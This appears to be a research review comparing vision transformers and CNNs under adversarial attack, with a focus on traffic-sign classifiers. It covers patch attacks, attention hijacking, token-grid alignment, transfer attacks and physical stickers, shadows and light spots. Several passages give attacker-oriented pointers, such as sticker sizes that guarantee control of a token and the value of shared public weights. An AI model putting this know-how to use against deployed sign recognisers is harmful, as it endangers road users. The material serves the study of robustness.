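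Later work supports the finding that transformers are vulnerable to phase changes, but not that they are harder to fool in general. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review, describes ResNets as fairly stable under small phase changes, while ViT, DeiT and Swin lose much of their accuracy even when the changes are invisible. According to the review, self-attention gives no inherent protection, and strong PGD attacks reduce the accuracy of both families to nearly zero. *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (2024) reached a similar conclusion using attacks that have access only to the predicted label. The transformers were harder to fool with methods designed for CNNs, but when the method was designed for transformers, ResNet-50 was harder to fool than Swin-T and three sizes of DeiT.

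It is uncertain how much of this carries over to signs, because sign crops contain little fine detail. Yu and colleagues point out that many of their crops show small, distant signs that are already blurry. Blurring the crops further, which removes fast waves, raised ResNet-152's error by just one point, whereas noise, which adds fast waves, raised it by almost 29. This CNN evidently doesn't need fine texture to classify signs, but false texture still causes errors.

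Among ordinary corruptions, ViT-B/32 was weaker than ResNet-152 on smooth, low-frequency ones. Its error was higher at all five strengths of fog, reaching 46.7% against 41.9% in the thickest. Under the strongest brightening, the ViT's error was 49.8% and the ResNet's 34.3%, although the ResNet's figure varied considerably between seeds. Snow and frost, which add flecks and sharp crystals, hurt the ResNet more. The frequency explanation predicts this pattern, which appeared here on real sign images with no attacker involved. An attacker with full access to a sign ViT would therefore do well to try broad, smooth changes as well as the fine-grained ones that PGD usually produces.

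## Can a small patch mislead a transformer more easily than a CNN?

A small patch can mislead a transformer more easily than a CNN on ordinary photographs if the attacker computes the patch for the network under attack. In the best-controlled comparison, a single small patch fooled a ViT on twice as many images as a CNN of similar size with the same training. Accidental damage to parts of the picture, however, hurt the CNN more. Swin, the transformer with local windows, resisted the patches about as well as the CNNs. None of these tests used traffic signs, but they are the closest laboratory evidence on stickers, because a patch resembles a sticker more than faint noise over the whole image does.

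### How one token can take over

ViT-B/16 works with 197 tokens, one for each of the 196 squares and an extra one for the final decision, called the class token. Suppose that the class token's attention scores for all 197 tokens are equal. Softmax then gives each token a weight of 1/197, or about 0.5%. If an attacker paints one square so that its score rises by 7, its weight becomes

e⁷ / (e⁷ + 196) = 1,097 / 1,293 ≈ 85%

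The other 196 tokens share the remaining 15%, so most of what the class token receives in this layer now comes from a square that covers 0.5% of the picture. *Give Me Your Attention*, discussed below, presents an attack that exploits this effect, and *STRAP-ViT* (2026), a paper on patch defences, calls it an attention hijack.

The same arithmetic can protect the network. If mud or glare covers a square and its score falls 7 below the rest, its weight drops to about 0.0005%, so the damaged square adds almost nothing to the average. Attention can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the altered square gets a low or high score. An attacker can search for a pattern that produces a high score, whereas mud has no particular tendency to produce one.

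In a CNN such as ResNet-50, the last feature map is a 7×7 grid, and average pooling gives each of the 49 positions a fixed weight of about 2%. An attacker can't change these weights, unlike a transformer's attention weights, and has to change the values being averaged instead. One patch can change the values at many of the 49 positions at once, because the receptive fields at that depth are large and overlap.

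Swin lies between a ViT and a CNN. In its first stage, each token covers 4×4 pixels and attends only to the 49 tokens in its own window. Raising one token's attention score by 7 gives it 1,097 / (1,097 + 48), or about 96% of the weight, so capture inside a window is even easier than in a ViT. But the first stage has 64 windows, and the captured one doesn't affect the other 63 in that layer. In the last stage, a single window spans the whole image, but each token summarises 32×32 pixels, and a 16×16 patch fills only a quarter of that area. Swin also has no class token to capture, and it averages its final tokens equally, as a CNN does.

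The temperature, a number that divides all scores before softmax, controls how strongly softmax favors the highest score. A temperature of 2 cuts the attacker's lead from 7 to 3.5 and the captured weight from 85% to about 14%.

Researchers have measured attention capture directly, but in a robot controller rather than a classifier. *DRIFT* (2026) describes an attack on a model that takes camera images and a written instruction. The patch covered 3.5% of the image tokens in one camera view. That region received 1.7% of the attention from the word "bowl" to that view without the patch, and 28% to 33% with it during the first three steps of a failed attempt. This is far above the patch's share of the image tokens, but well below the 85% in the worked example.

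### Two pairs of networks with the same training

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared transformers and CNNs of similar size that were trained the same way. They used DeiT, a transformer whose training method needs no extra data, and trained ResNets with the same settings. On ImageNet, DeiT-S (22 million parameters) reached 79.9% accuracy and ResNet-50 (25 million) reached 78.8%. In a smaller pair, DeiT-T reached 72.2% and ResNet-18 reached 69.4%.

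The white-box attack filled one 16×16 square with random noise, then changed the noise over 10,000 steps to raise the network's error, with no limit on how much a pixel's value could change. To compare this with accidental damage, Gu and colleagues applied 15 kinds of natural corruption at the highest strength to randomly chosen squares. They counted errors only on images that both networks in a pair had classified correctly, so differences in clean accuracy could not distort the result.

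| What happens to the image | ResNet-50 wrong | DeiT-S wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Natural corruption of 32 squares | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| Natural corruption of 96 squares | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| Natural corruption of 160 squares | 43.4% | 22.1% |
| Natural corruption of all 196 squares | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| 1 adversarial patch | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2 adversarial patches | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 3 adversarial patches | 77.1% | 99.9% |
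| 4 adversarial patches | 87.2% | 100% |

The transformer made twice as many errors as the ResNet when an attacker controlled one square of the picture, but fewer than half as many when half the picture was damaged at random. The smaller pair of models ranked the same way in both tests, with one adversarial patch fooling DeiT-T on 63.3% of images and ResNet-18 on 39.4%.

The result also held when the attacker had to produce one chosen label. A single patch did this on 24.9% of images for DeiT-S and 7.4% for ResNet-50. Successful patches also took fewer steps on the transformer, needing at least 294 on average for DeiT-S and 455 for ResNet-50.

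Two findings suggest that attention makes transformers easier to fool with a patch. Raising the attention temperature, a defence proposed by Gu and colleagues, made the transformer harder to fool. MLP-Mixer, which cuts the image into squares as a ViT does but has no self-attention, was fooled by a patch on 31.4% of images, close to ResNet-50's rate and about half that of DeiT-S. This suggests that cutting the image into squares is not enough to create the weakness.

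How far a typical patch dominates is less certain. Gu and colleagues' explanation assumes that the attacked token's attention weight comes close to 100%, but they measured the gradient, which shows how strongly the output depends on each pixel. For DeiT-S, the patch accounted for 2.0% of the total gradient, four times its share of the image area. For ResNet-50, it accounted for 0.4%. Gradient share and attention weight are different quantities, but these figures suggest that a patch can cause an error without receiving nearly all the attention weight.

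### Why ordinary attacks can miss the weakness

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, found a reason why earlier patch tests may have flattered transformers. A patch can alter the output of an attention layer in two ways, by changing the values that tokens pass on or by changing the weights. If A is the matrix of weights and V the matrix of values, a small change in the output is approximately

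Δ(AV) ≈ A·ΔV + ΔA·V

PGD follows the gradient, and in the trained transformers the gradient through the attention weights was typically about a twentieth as large as the gradient through the values. The attack therefore mostly changes the values rather than the attention weights.

In the worked example, raising the attacked token's score from 0 to 1 increases its weight only from 0.5% to 1.4%, while raising it from 4 to 5 increases the weight from 22% to 43%. The first steps toward capturing attention therefore have little effect, so an attack that chooses each step by its immediate effect is unlikely to take them.

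Lovisotto and colleagues therefore designed the patch to raise both the network's error and the attention scores that other tokens assign to the patch's token. They measured these scores before softmax, where a one-unit increase counts the same whatever the starting score. One patch can raise the scores from many tokens at once because, in trained networks, the queries tend to lie in one cluster and the keys in another. Moving a single key towards the queries makes it a better match for nearly all of them.

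The experiments used 16×16 patches on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table compares plain PGD with the strongest attack tried on each network. That attack adds momentum (a running average of past gradients) and, for the transformers, the attention goal.

| Robust accuracy | No attack | Corner, plain PGD | Corner, strongest | Centre, plain PGD | Centre, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 55.1% | 49.0% | 41.5% | 31.1% |
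| DeiT-T | 69.4% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 23.5% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 36.0% | 13.1% | 44.2% | 11.7% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 13.5% | 0.1% | 14.5% | 0.2% |

With the patch in the centre, DeiT-B appears slightly harder to fool than ResNet-50 under plain PGD (44.2% to 41.5%). Under the stronger attack, DeiT-B falls 19 points behind, so testing with plain PGD alone would have ranked the two models wrongly.

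Most of that reversal came from momentum, which can be used to attack any network. Momentum alone cut DeiT-B's accuracy to 20.9%, and the attention goal removed another nine points. On ViT-B, momentum left so little accuracy that the attention goal could remove only two or three more points. The transformers' weakness to patches therefore doesn't depend on a specialized attack, although the attention goal makes it worse.

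The networks in this table did not have matched training, unlike those of Gu and colleagues. DeiT-B and ViT-B have nearly the same architecture, yet plain PGD left DeiT-B with 36.0% accuracy and ViT-B with 13.5%, so training can shift these figures by as much as the choice between a transformer and a CNN. The transformers still did worse than the CNNs, as in the matched comparison. This was true even under a black-box attack that used random search instead of gradients, which left ResNet-50 with 70.8%, DeiT-B with 57.3% and ViT-B with 49.8%.

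Attention can also spread a patch's effect to distant parts of a scene. Lovisotto and colleagues attacked DETR, a detector that feeds CNN features into a transformer, by placing a 64×64 patch near the top left corner of street and household photographs. The patch covered less than 0.64% of the image, yet in one version of DETR, average precision, a standard detection score, fell from 54.4 to 2.1, even though the scoring left out detections that mostly overlapped the patch. An attack that targeted only the first attention layer, without using the detector's output, worked equally well. This result applies to detection, where a patch beside a sign might matter, whereas a classifier receives only the cropped sign.

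### Position and the token grid

The patch's position matters much more for a CNN than for a transformer. Gu and colleagues attacked each of the 196 positions in turn. Success rates for DeiT were similar across the image, while those for the ResNets were highest around the centre. ImageNet photographs usually show their subject in the middle, so the researchers repeated the ResNet test on photographs with the subject in a corner, and the centre was still the most vulnerable area. They suggest that a pixel in the middle affects more of a CNN's later features than a pixel at the edge.

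The table above shows the same pattern. Under the strongest attack, moving the patch from the corner to the centre lowered ResNet-50's score by about 18 points and DeiT-B's by less than two. A sign sits in the middle of its crop, as does much of the area where a sticker could go, so the centre results are the better guide. They show a smaller gap between CNNs and transformers than the corner results do.

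Unlike CNNs, transformers are sensitive to how the patch lines up with the grid that divides the image into squares. In the tests described so far, the patch covered exactly one square, which gave the attacker full control of one token. When Gu and colleagues placed it at random positions, where it usually overlapped two or four squares, the share of images on which it fooled DeiT-S fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. They report that this was still higher than for the ResNet.

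Lovisotto and colleagues varied the size of the patch instead, keeping it inside one square. The strongest attack left DeiT-B with 13.1% accuracy when the patch filled the square, 39.2% when it measured 12×12 pixels and 65.3% when it measured 8×8. These results help explain the drop at random positions. On average, a 16×16 patch placed at random covers 75% of the width and height of the square it overlaps most, or 56% of its area, the same share as a 12×12 patch. The misplaced patch has an advantage over the smaller one because the rest of it falls on neighboring squares, giving the attacker partial control of those tokens too.

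Moving a finished patch is a harsher test than computing a new one for each position. After a shift of one pixel, the patches from Gu and colleagues fooled DeiT-S on only about 0.3% of images and ResNet-50 on about 0.1%. After a shift of 16 pixels, which put the patch exactly on the next square of the transformer's grid, they fooled DeiT-S on about 8% of images and DeiT-T on almost 30%, while the rate for ResNet-50 stayed below 1%. The researchers call the shifted patches highly effective, but the rate for DeiT-S was far below the 61.5% achieved by the original patches. Still, the difference between the 1-pixel and 16-pixel results is clear evidence that alignment with the grid affects how well the attack works on transformers.

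### Concentrated and scattered changes

A patch changes pixels more strongly than PGD noise does, and all its changes are in one place. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) varied these two properties separately in *Patch-Fool*, again on ImageNet. Their attack finds the square that receives the most attention in the fifth layer, then optimises its pixels to raise the error and increase the attention it receives. ResNets have no attention scores, so for them the attack picks the square to which the output is most sensitive.

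When an attack could change one square of the image by any amount, the transformer DeiT-S kept 6.3% accuracy and the CNN ResNet-50 kept 24.0%. The gap was much smaller between the larger DeiT-B and ResNet-152. DeiT-B kept 22.1% before the attention goal was added to the attack and 19.0% after, while ResNet-152 kept 22.6%. The CNN's advantage thus depends on which model sizes a study compares.

Fu and colleagues then kept the number of changed pixels at about 250, or 0.5% of the image, and spread them over more squares:

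| Where the 250 pixels may lie | DeiT-S robust accuracy | ResNet-50 robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| 4 squares | 3.6% | 6.9% |
| 16 squares | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| All 196 squares | 3.6% | 0.2% |

ResNet-50 was harder to attack than DeiT-S when the changed pixels were packed together, but not when they could be anywhere in the image, where it was the easier target. Its advantage against packed pixels also depended on how many the attack could change. With only a tenth as many, about 25 inside a single square, DeiT-S kept 69.0% and ResNet-50 kept 57.0%.

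The strength of the change mattered in the same way. When each pixel in one square could move by at most 8/255, DeiT-S kept 66.8% and ResNet-50 kept 51.2%. At 128/255 the order reversed, with DeiT-S at 14.5% and ResNet-50 at 24.6%. So these transformers were harder to fool with weak or sparse changes and easier to fool with dense, strong ones, which are the kind a printed sticker makes.

Fu and colleagues' weak-change result does not fully agree with Gu and colleagues' matched comparison. When Gu and colleagues limited a single patch to changes of 8/255, it fooled DeiT-S slightly more often than ResNet-50, on 4.1% of images against 2.9%. Fu and colleagues used official pretrained networks, so their ResNet and DeiT were trained differently. They also chose the most vulnerable square in each image. Either difference could explain the disagreement, so the exact point at which the ranking reverses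 can't be assumed to hold for other models.

### Studies in which the transformer wins

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, reported results much more favorable to transformers. They blacked out randomly chosen squares in ImageNet photographs. With half the squares blacked out, the transformer DeiT-S still classified 70% of the images correctly, while ResNet-50, a CNN with almost the same number of parameters, classified 0.1% correctly. With 90% blacked out, DeiT-B still classified 37% correctly.

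Attention maps showed the protective effect: early layers drew on all areas of the image, but deeper layers concentrated on the squares that remained visible. The final features, which the network used for its decision, also changed less in the transformer. With half the image removed, their correlation with the features of the original image was 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for ResNet-50. The transformers kept their lead over ResNet-50 when the researchers shifted the masks off the token grid or blacked out single pixels. Accuracy was lower overall with single pixels than with whole squares.

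Blacking out squares removes information without adding a pattern designed to attract attention. The result therefore agrees with what Gu and colleagues found for natural corruption, but it is little evidence of how the models would handle an attack. Naseer and colleagues also tested adversarial patches, and the transformers resisted those better too, which is harder to reconcile with Gu and colleagues' findings.

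These patches were universal, so a single pattern had to cause errors on many different photographs. Gu and colleagues computed a new patch for each image because they considered universal patches too weak for testing one square at a time. When they pasted a patch made for one image onto another, it fooled DeiT-T on only 6.4% of images. An attack that uses one pattern for every image may therefore miss the pattern that would capture attention in a particular image.

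The networks were also trained differently. Naseer and colleagues list their ResNet-50 as trained without augmentation, which means altering training images to make a network more robust, and their DeiT models as trained with it. DeiT's usual recipe erases random rectangles from training images and uses CutMix, which pastes pieces of one image into another. The transformer had therefore trained on images with missing and foreign parts, while the ResNet had not. *In Transformer We Trust?* points out that many early claims that transformers are robust rest on unfair comparisons, although it is referring mainly to comparisons of large transformers with small CNNs.

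Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, found that the transformer's whole lead against patch attacks came from data augmentation, a training method that also works on CNNs. Their attack pasted up to four textured patches, covering at most 10% of the image. The transformer, DeiT-S, kept 47.7% accuracy, while a CNN, ResNet-50, kept 19.7% when trained without augmentation. The ResNet reached 49.1% when trained with CutMix augmentation, and 52.4% with a second kind.

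With comparable training, the ResNet still beat DeiT-S in both tests, but by about five points in the one by Bai and colleagues and by 31 in the one by Gu and colleagues. The textured patches used by Bai and colleagues come from a fixed collection, which gives the attack less freedom to build a pattern that attracts attention. They can also cover 20 times the area of a single square, which gives it more room to hide the object. These differences probably explain the narrower gap, though nobody has run both attacks on the same networks.

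Recent work has not repeated the matched test. The newest comparison that includes Swin is Kumar and Agarwal's *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), but it used ten patches that other researchers had computed on three small CNNs. The patches lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 82.7% to 60.9%, ViT-B/16's from 85.1% to 82.7% and Swin-T's from 85.7% to 83.7%. Kumar and Agarwal attribute the transformers' smaller losses to global attention. However, Swin-T uses only local attention in most of its layers and did equally well, so a simpler explanation is that patches made for CNNs work better against other CNNs than against transformers. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) reports that black-box patches of a different design had high success against both families, which also counts against the idea that transformers are generally immune.

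### Does Swin escape?

Gu and colleagues trained several more architectures and attacked them with a single patch. All the CNNs resisted the attack better than all the ViTs. LeViT, which puts convolutional layers before its attention layers, fell in between, and Swin was as hard to fool as the CNNs. Gu and colleagues suggest that Swin's local windows keep one patch from reaching the whole image, and that shifting the windows gives the patch different neighbors in each layer.

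This explanation fits the arithmetic of the windows, but it is a conjecture, and the attack was a weak test of it because it only raised the network's error and had no goal adapted to Swin's attention. The table from Lovisotto and colleagues shows how much of a transformer's weakness an ordinary attack can miss. Many detectors now use deformable attention, in which each token reads from only a few chosen positions. According to *Corrupting Attention* (2026), patches designed for ordinary attention do not transfer to these detectors. Other researchers then built an attack for them, in which one patch redirects the reading positions towards a second patch. An attack adapted to Swin's windows might also succeed.

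Local attention also seems to make a transformer more vulnerable to faint noise. When Fu and colleagues applied PGD to whole images at a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of a brightness step, Swin-T kept 38.8% accuracy, DeiT-S 53.7% and ResNet-50 35.0%. Swin thus behaved more like a CNN, being harder than a ViT to fool with a patch but easier to fool with faint noise. *PatchGuard* (2025), a study of transformers that look for defects in images, gives a possible reason for the weakness to noise. It argues that when a token averages over many others, an attacker needs a larger change to move the result. A small attention window limits how far a patch's influence can spread, but it also leaves fewer tokens over which noise can average out.

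Swin responded to patches much as the CNNs did, even though its weights depend on the image. This suggests that a sign classifier is more vulnerable to patches when it combines such weights with a view of the whole image.

### From photographs to signs

The finding most likely to carry over to traffic signs is that strong, concentrated changes harm a ViT more than a CNN. A sticker changes every pixel it covers, often by most of the brightness range, and leaves the rest of the sign unchanged. Dirt, snow and peeling film are closer to natural corruption, so a ViT may well do better than a CNN on neglected signs but worse on signs that someone has deliberately altered.

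A sticker's alignment with the token grid will be worse on the road. If a sign is 32 pixels wide in the camera image, a classifier with 224×224 input enlarges it seven times. When the detector draws its box one camera pixel too far to the left, the sticker therefore moves seven pixels relative to the grid. This offset will change from frame to frame, so an attacker can't rely on covering exactly one square.

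However, this protects a ViT only against small stickers. A sticker at least 31 pixels wide and high in the enlarged image contains at least one complete 16×16 square wherever the grid falls, so the attacker fully controls at least one token in every frame. If a sign 75 centimetres wide fills the crop, 31 pixels correspond to about 10 centimetres. The attacker must still find a pattern that works at every offset, which is difficult. The tests on photographs used patches computed for one fixed position, so they do not show how much harder this is for either family.

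Larger stickers also make both families fail more often. Four adversarial patches, covering about 2% of the image, were enough to fool ResNet-50 on 87% of photographs and DeiT-S on all of them. If a sticker covers a tenth of a sign and the attacker can control its pixels precisely, the two families may fail equally often. In practice, the attacker's control is much coarser. In the example with the 32-pixel sign, a 16×16 square in the enlarged image comes from only about five camera pixels, so most of a fine pattern would be lost before it reached the network. From a distance, a ViT classifier might receive little more than a colored blob, and nobody has shown that a blob can capture its attention.

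Signs also contain less spare information than photographs. A photo of a dog with half its squares blacked out may still show an ear and some fur, which is why DeiT-S could recognise so many damaged pictures. A 30 sign and an 80 sign differ in one digit. If a sticker hides that digit, neither a transformer nor a CNN can recover it by ignoring the sticker. Tests on signs therefore need a plain sticker of the same size and in the same position as a control. *Vision Transformers* (2025), which tried patches from CNN detectors on ViT classifiers, lists comparisons with random-noise patches as future work.

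Patches computed for one ImageNet photograph rarely worked on another, but those photographs have little in common. Stop signs all look nearly the same, so a pattern that captures attention on one is more likely to do so on the next. The low success of universal patches on photographs could therefore understate the risk to a ViT that classifies signs.

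## Do physical attacks designed on a CNN still work against a transformer?

They still work, but much less often than against the CNN they were designed on. In the most direct study on signs, shadows, light spots and stickers computed on small CNNs made transformers misread 24% to 59% of the images and ResNets 24% to 58%. Which family did better depended on the attack and the dataset. The families differ more on general photographs, where faint pixel changes computed on a CNN usually fail against a ViT, although newer ways of computing them fail much less often.

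### Attacking a network one cannot reach

Someone who attacks a public sign with a sticker has to design the sticker in advance, without knowing which networks will classify the sign. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider black-box attacks more realistic than white-box ones in *The Outline of Deception*, a study of patches that follow the edge of a sign.

An attacker who owns the right model of car can test a finished pattern on it. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, did this with two production cars. They drove each car past a printed pattern ten times and watched the dashboard for a false sign. Between runs they moved the car away and cleared its memory. This method can check a pattern but is far too slow to search for one. The shadow attack of Zhong and colleagues needed roughly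 300 queries per success with a faint shadow, which would take five hours of driving at one pass a minute. It also needs the classifier's confidence scores, which a dashboard doesn't show.

That leaves the transfer attack. Some algebra shows why it can succeed even when the surrogate and the target have little in common. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss and h the gradient of the surrogate's. The attacker knows only h, and moves each pixel value by ε in the direction of sign(hᵢ). The target's loss then rises by about

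ε · (g₁·sign(h₁) + g₂·sign(h₂) + … + gₙ·sign(hₙ))

Suppose all entries of g have the same size, and g and h have the same sign for a fraction p of the n pixel values. The sum is then 2p − 1 times what an attacker with full access would achieve. At p = 50%, the attack has no effect. At p = 55%, it has a tenth of the full effect, which is still about 39 times the typical effect of random noise of the same strength on a 224×224 color image. Slight agreement can be enough for an attack to work because it adds up over about 150,000 values.

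The approximation holds only for small changes, and stickers and shadows are large ones. Whether these attacks transfer depends more on whether the two networks rely on the same features. Any network that tells a 50 sign from an 80 sign has to use the first digit, so a shadow that makes the digit hard to read should make both CNNs and transformers less accurate. There is no similar reason to expect a speckled pattern that happens to activate one network's filters to work on the other. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and Ji and colleagues note that no explanation of why adversarial changes work is widely accepted.

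### Four classifiers, one set of altered signs

MohajerAnsari and colleagues proposed a defence called LAMDA, but their results for undefended networks are the most useful here. They trained ResNet-18, ResNet-34, Swin-T and ViT-B/16 on clean signs in the same way. They then computed three attacks on two fixed networks, gtsrb-cnn and lisa-cnn: the shadows of Zhong and colleagues, the light spots of Hsiao and colleagues, and the RP2 stickers of Eykholt and colleagues. They gave the resulting images unchanged to all four classifiers. The table shows the share each classifier identified correctly.

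| Dataset and model | No attack | Shadow | Light | RP2 sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 61.4% | 75.8% | 50.4% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-34 | 96.1% | 56.7% | 73.8% | 55.3% |
| GTSRB, Swin-T | 99.5% | 71.1% | 75.6% | 66.9% |
| GTSRB, ViT-B/16 | 99.0% | 68.1% | 71.1% | 58.9% |
| LISA, ResNet-18 | 99.3% | 61.6% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| LISA, ResNet-34 | 98.6% | 58.4% | 42.3% | 56.8% |
| LISA, Swin-T | 98.7% | 60.5% | 40.8% | 53.0% |
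| LISA, ViT-B/16 | 98.9% | 60.2% | 43.3% | 43.6% |

On GTSRB the ResNets started about three points behind. That gap isn't inherent to the architecture, since both ResNets reached almost 100% when MohajerAnsari and colleagues trained them with LAMDA's extra loss terms. Averaging the two models in each family, and also subtracting accuracy under attack from clean accuracy, gives a fairer comparison:

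| Dataset and attack | ResNets, accuracy | Transformers, accuracy | ResNets, points lost | Transformers, points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, shadow | 59.0% | 69.6% | 37.0 | 29.6 |
| GTSRB, light | 74.8% | 73.4% | 21.2 | 25.9 |
| GTSRB, RP2 | 52.9% | 62.9% | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| LISA, shadow | 60.0% | 60.4% | 39.0 | 38.4 |
| LISA, light | 45.3% | 42.0% | 53.6 | 56.8 |
| LISA, RP2 | 54.1% | 48.3% | 44.8 | 50.5 |

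On GTSRB, the transformers are about ten points more accurate than the ResNets under shadow and sticker attacks, but their lead shrinks to about seven points when measured by how much accuracy each model loses. Under light attacks, the two families are nearly tied in accuracy, but the ResNets lose clearly fewer points. On LISA, the two families do equally well under shadows, and the ResNets do better under light and stickers.

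Models within each family varied a good deal around the averages. On GTSRB, both transformers lost less than both ResNets under shadows and stickers, and both lost more under light. Under stickers, though, ViT-B/16 lost 40.1 points, only slightly less than ResNet-34's 40.8. On LISA, the two families' losses overlapped under all three attacks. ResNet-34 did worse than ResNet-18 under shadows and light on both datasets, and better under stickers, so even the ranking of two CNNs of the same design depends on the attack.

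Under the light attack, scores depended far more on the dataset than on the model family. Every model scored 27 to 35 points lower on LISA than on GTSRB, while the family averages differed by at most about three points on either dataset. Chance may account for some of the smaller gaps. MohajerAnsari and colleagues trained 72 models, one for each combination of nine loss settings, four networks and two datasets, so their results don't show how much a network's score would change with a different random seed.

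With stickers applied, Swin-T scored 8.0 points higher than ViT-B/16 on GTSRB and 9.4 points higher on LISA. Gu and colleagues found the same order for adversarial patches on photographs. The LISA results match their whole pattern, with Swin-T between the two ResNets and ViT-B/16 well below them. On GTSRB, however, ViT-B/16 scored higher than both ResNets. The stickers were also designed on a small CNN and could not be designed to target attention, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

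The shadow attack fooled all four networks much less often than it fooled the CNNs on which Zhong and colleagues developed it. Shadows of average darkness caused those CNNs to misclassify more than 90% of images. In the transfer test, shadows caused errors on 29% to 43% of GTSRB images and 38% to 42% of LISA images. The comparison is rough because the shadows may not have been equally dark, but a drop this large suggests that much of an attack's success depends on fitting the pattern to the network it targets. The ResNets also benefited from the mismatch, since ResNet-34 is very different from the tiny LISA-CNN even though both use convolutional filters.

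Attacks computed on CNNs should, if anything, make transformers look more robust than they are. Yet the transformers did worse than the CNNs in three of the six comparisons and matched them in a fourth. This is evidence against transformers being much more robust to ordinary physical attacks in general. It doesn't show that they are weaker, because MohajerAnsari and colleagues, as they acknowledge, never adapted an attack to the model under test.

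They also photographed one real "speed limit 35" sign from 76, 203, 292 and 458 centimetres away, with two printed bars carrying an RP2 pattern over about 19% of it. Each of the four undefended networks classified all four photographs, and 6 of the 16 readings were correct. The attack therefore still worked often enough after printing and transfer to be a concern. But 16 readings are almost useless for comparing the two families. If the six correct readings fell at random among eight from ResNets and eight from transformers, a split of five to one or more uneven would occur about one time in eight. The readings are also not independent, since they all come from the same sign, stickers and four photographs.

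### Transfer between families, and between CNNs

Researchers have measured transfer much more thoroughly on general images. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) computed attacks on every model in a mixed group of CNNs and transformers and tried them on all the others. Each pair of models was tested on 1,000 images that both classified correctly, so that unequal clean accuracy wouldn't distort the comparison. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and PGD with momentum, and the paper reports the highest transfer rate of the three. The table gives part of the ImageNet results at a budget of 0.062, or about 16/255. BiT-50 is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger image collection, before training on ImageNet.

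| Attack computed on | Fools ViT-B/16 | Fools ViT-L/16 | Fools BiT-50 | Fools ResNet-50 | Fools ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 89.1% | 40.8% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 90.9% | – | 40.0% | 43.7% | 40.8% |
| BiT-50 | 9.8% | 8.4% | – | 24.7% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 18.8% | 55.3% | – | 86.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.9% | 22.1% | 54.1% | 89.4% | – |

Attacks transferred between the two ViTs and between the two ResNets at rates of 87% to 91%. The rate was only 19% to 26% from ResNets to ViTs, and 40% to 44% from ViTs to ResNets.

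The BiT row and column show that attacks can transfer as poorly between two CNNs as between a CNN and a transformer. BiT-50 is a CNN, yet attacks computed on it fooled ResNet-50 only 24.7% of the time, about as often as attacks computed on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16. Mahmood and colleagues therefore treat ViTs, BiTs and ResNets as three separate groups. Even that grouping is imperfect, because attacks transferred between two BiT models of different sizes only 25% to 28% of the time on ImageNet.

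The direction of the asymmetry also isn't always the same. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, attacks designed on ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-56 on 9.0% of images, while attacks designed on ResNet-56 fooled ViT-B/16 on 22.2%. Yu and colleagues reported far more extreme one-way transfer for signs than any of these results, but their figures are too inconsistent to settle the question.

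Li, Domico and colleagues (2023), in *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains*, measured attack transfer in both directions for networks adapted to a new task, as many sign classifiers are. They took six networks with ImageNet weights and trained only the final layer on three other datasets. They then ran PGD at 4/255 on each network, using only images that all six classified correctly. They combined each network's transfer rates into two scores, one for how well attacks computed on it fooled the others and one for how easily attacks computed on the others fooled it.

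On CIFAR-100, the ViT scored 0.88 as a source and 0.30 as a target, while the two ResNets averaged 0.59 and 0.96. Swin, DeiT and ConViT (a transformer that starts out with a bias towards local attention) fell in between at 0.71 and 0.60. By these scores, the ViT was the best network to compute an attack on and the hardest to fool with an attack computed on another network.

The test gave the ViT an advantage because each ResNet faced attacks from the other ResNet, its closest relative, while the group contained no second plain ViT. The differences between networks also appear only in a narrow range of budgets, since many of the networks reached a transfer rate of 100% at 8/255. DeiT's place in the middle group is hard to explain by architecture, since Li and colleagues count it as a hybrid only because it had a CNN teacher.

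Recent work on medical images confirms that ViTs share weaknesses. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports transfer rates of 91.1% to 93.4% among ViTs, compared with 72% to 82.4% among CNNs. If several car makers built sign classifiers from the same few sets of public ViT weights, an attack on one classifier might work on most of the others. The classifiers would resist stickers made on old sign CNNs but would be poorly protected against an attacker who downloaded the same weights.

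The supplement to the 2021 study, *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples Supplemental Material*, shows most clearly how much the surrogate matters. The attacker trained a surrogate on labels from the target, as Papernot and colleagues had done with signs. The images came from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and the perturbation budget was about 8/255. With all the training images and VGG-16, a CNN, as the surrogate, the attack reduced ResNet-56's accuracy to 4.8% and ViT-B/16's to 46.8%.

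When the surrogates were trained on only a tenth of the images, attacks designed on VGG-16 left the larger ViT-L/16 with 84.4% accuracy. Attacks designed on a ViT-B/32 trained from scratch left it with 92.4%, while those designed on a ViT-B/32 pre-trained on ImageNet-21K lowered its accuracy to 53.0%. Using a transformer surrogate therefore helped only when it was pre-trained, and the target had been pre-trained on ImageNet-21K too.

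A transformer could in principle compute the same thing as a CNN. If each attention head puts all its weight on the token at a different relative position, such as directly to the left or right, the heads' combined output is a convolution. The supplement checks for signs of this by mapping how each network's output changes as an image moves along its gradient and along a random direction. The maps of ViTs, BiTs and ResNets look quite different, which fits the low transfer rates. But each map covers only one image, so the maps illustrate the difference but don't explain why it exists.

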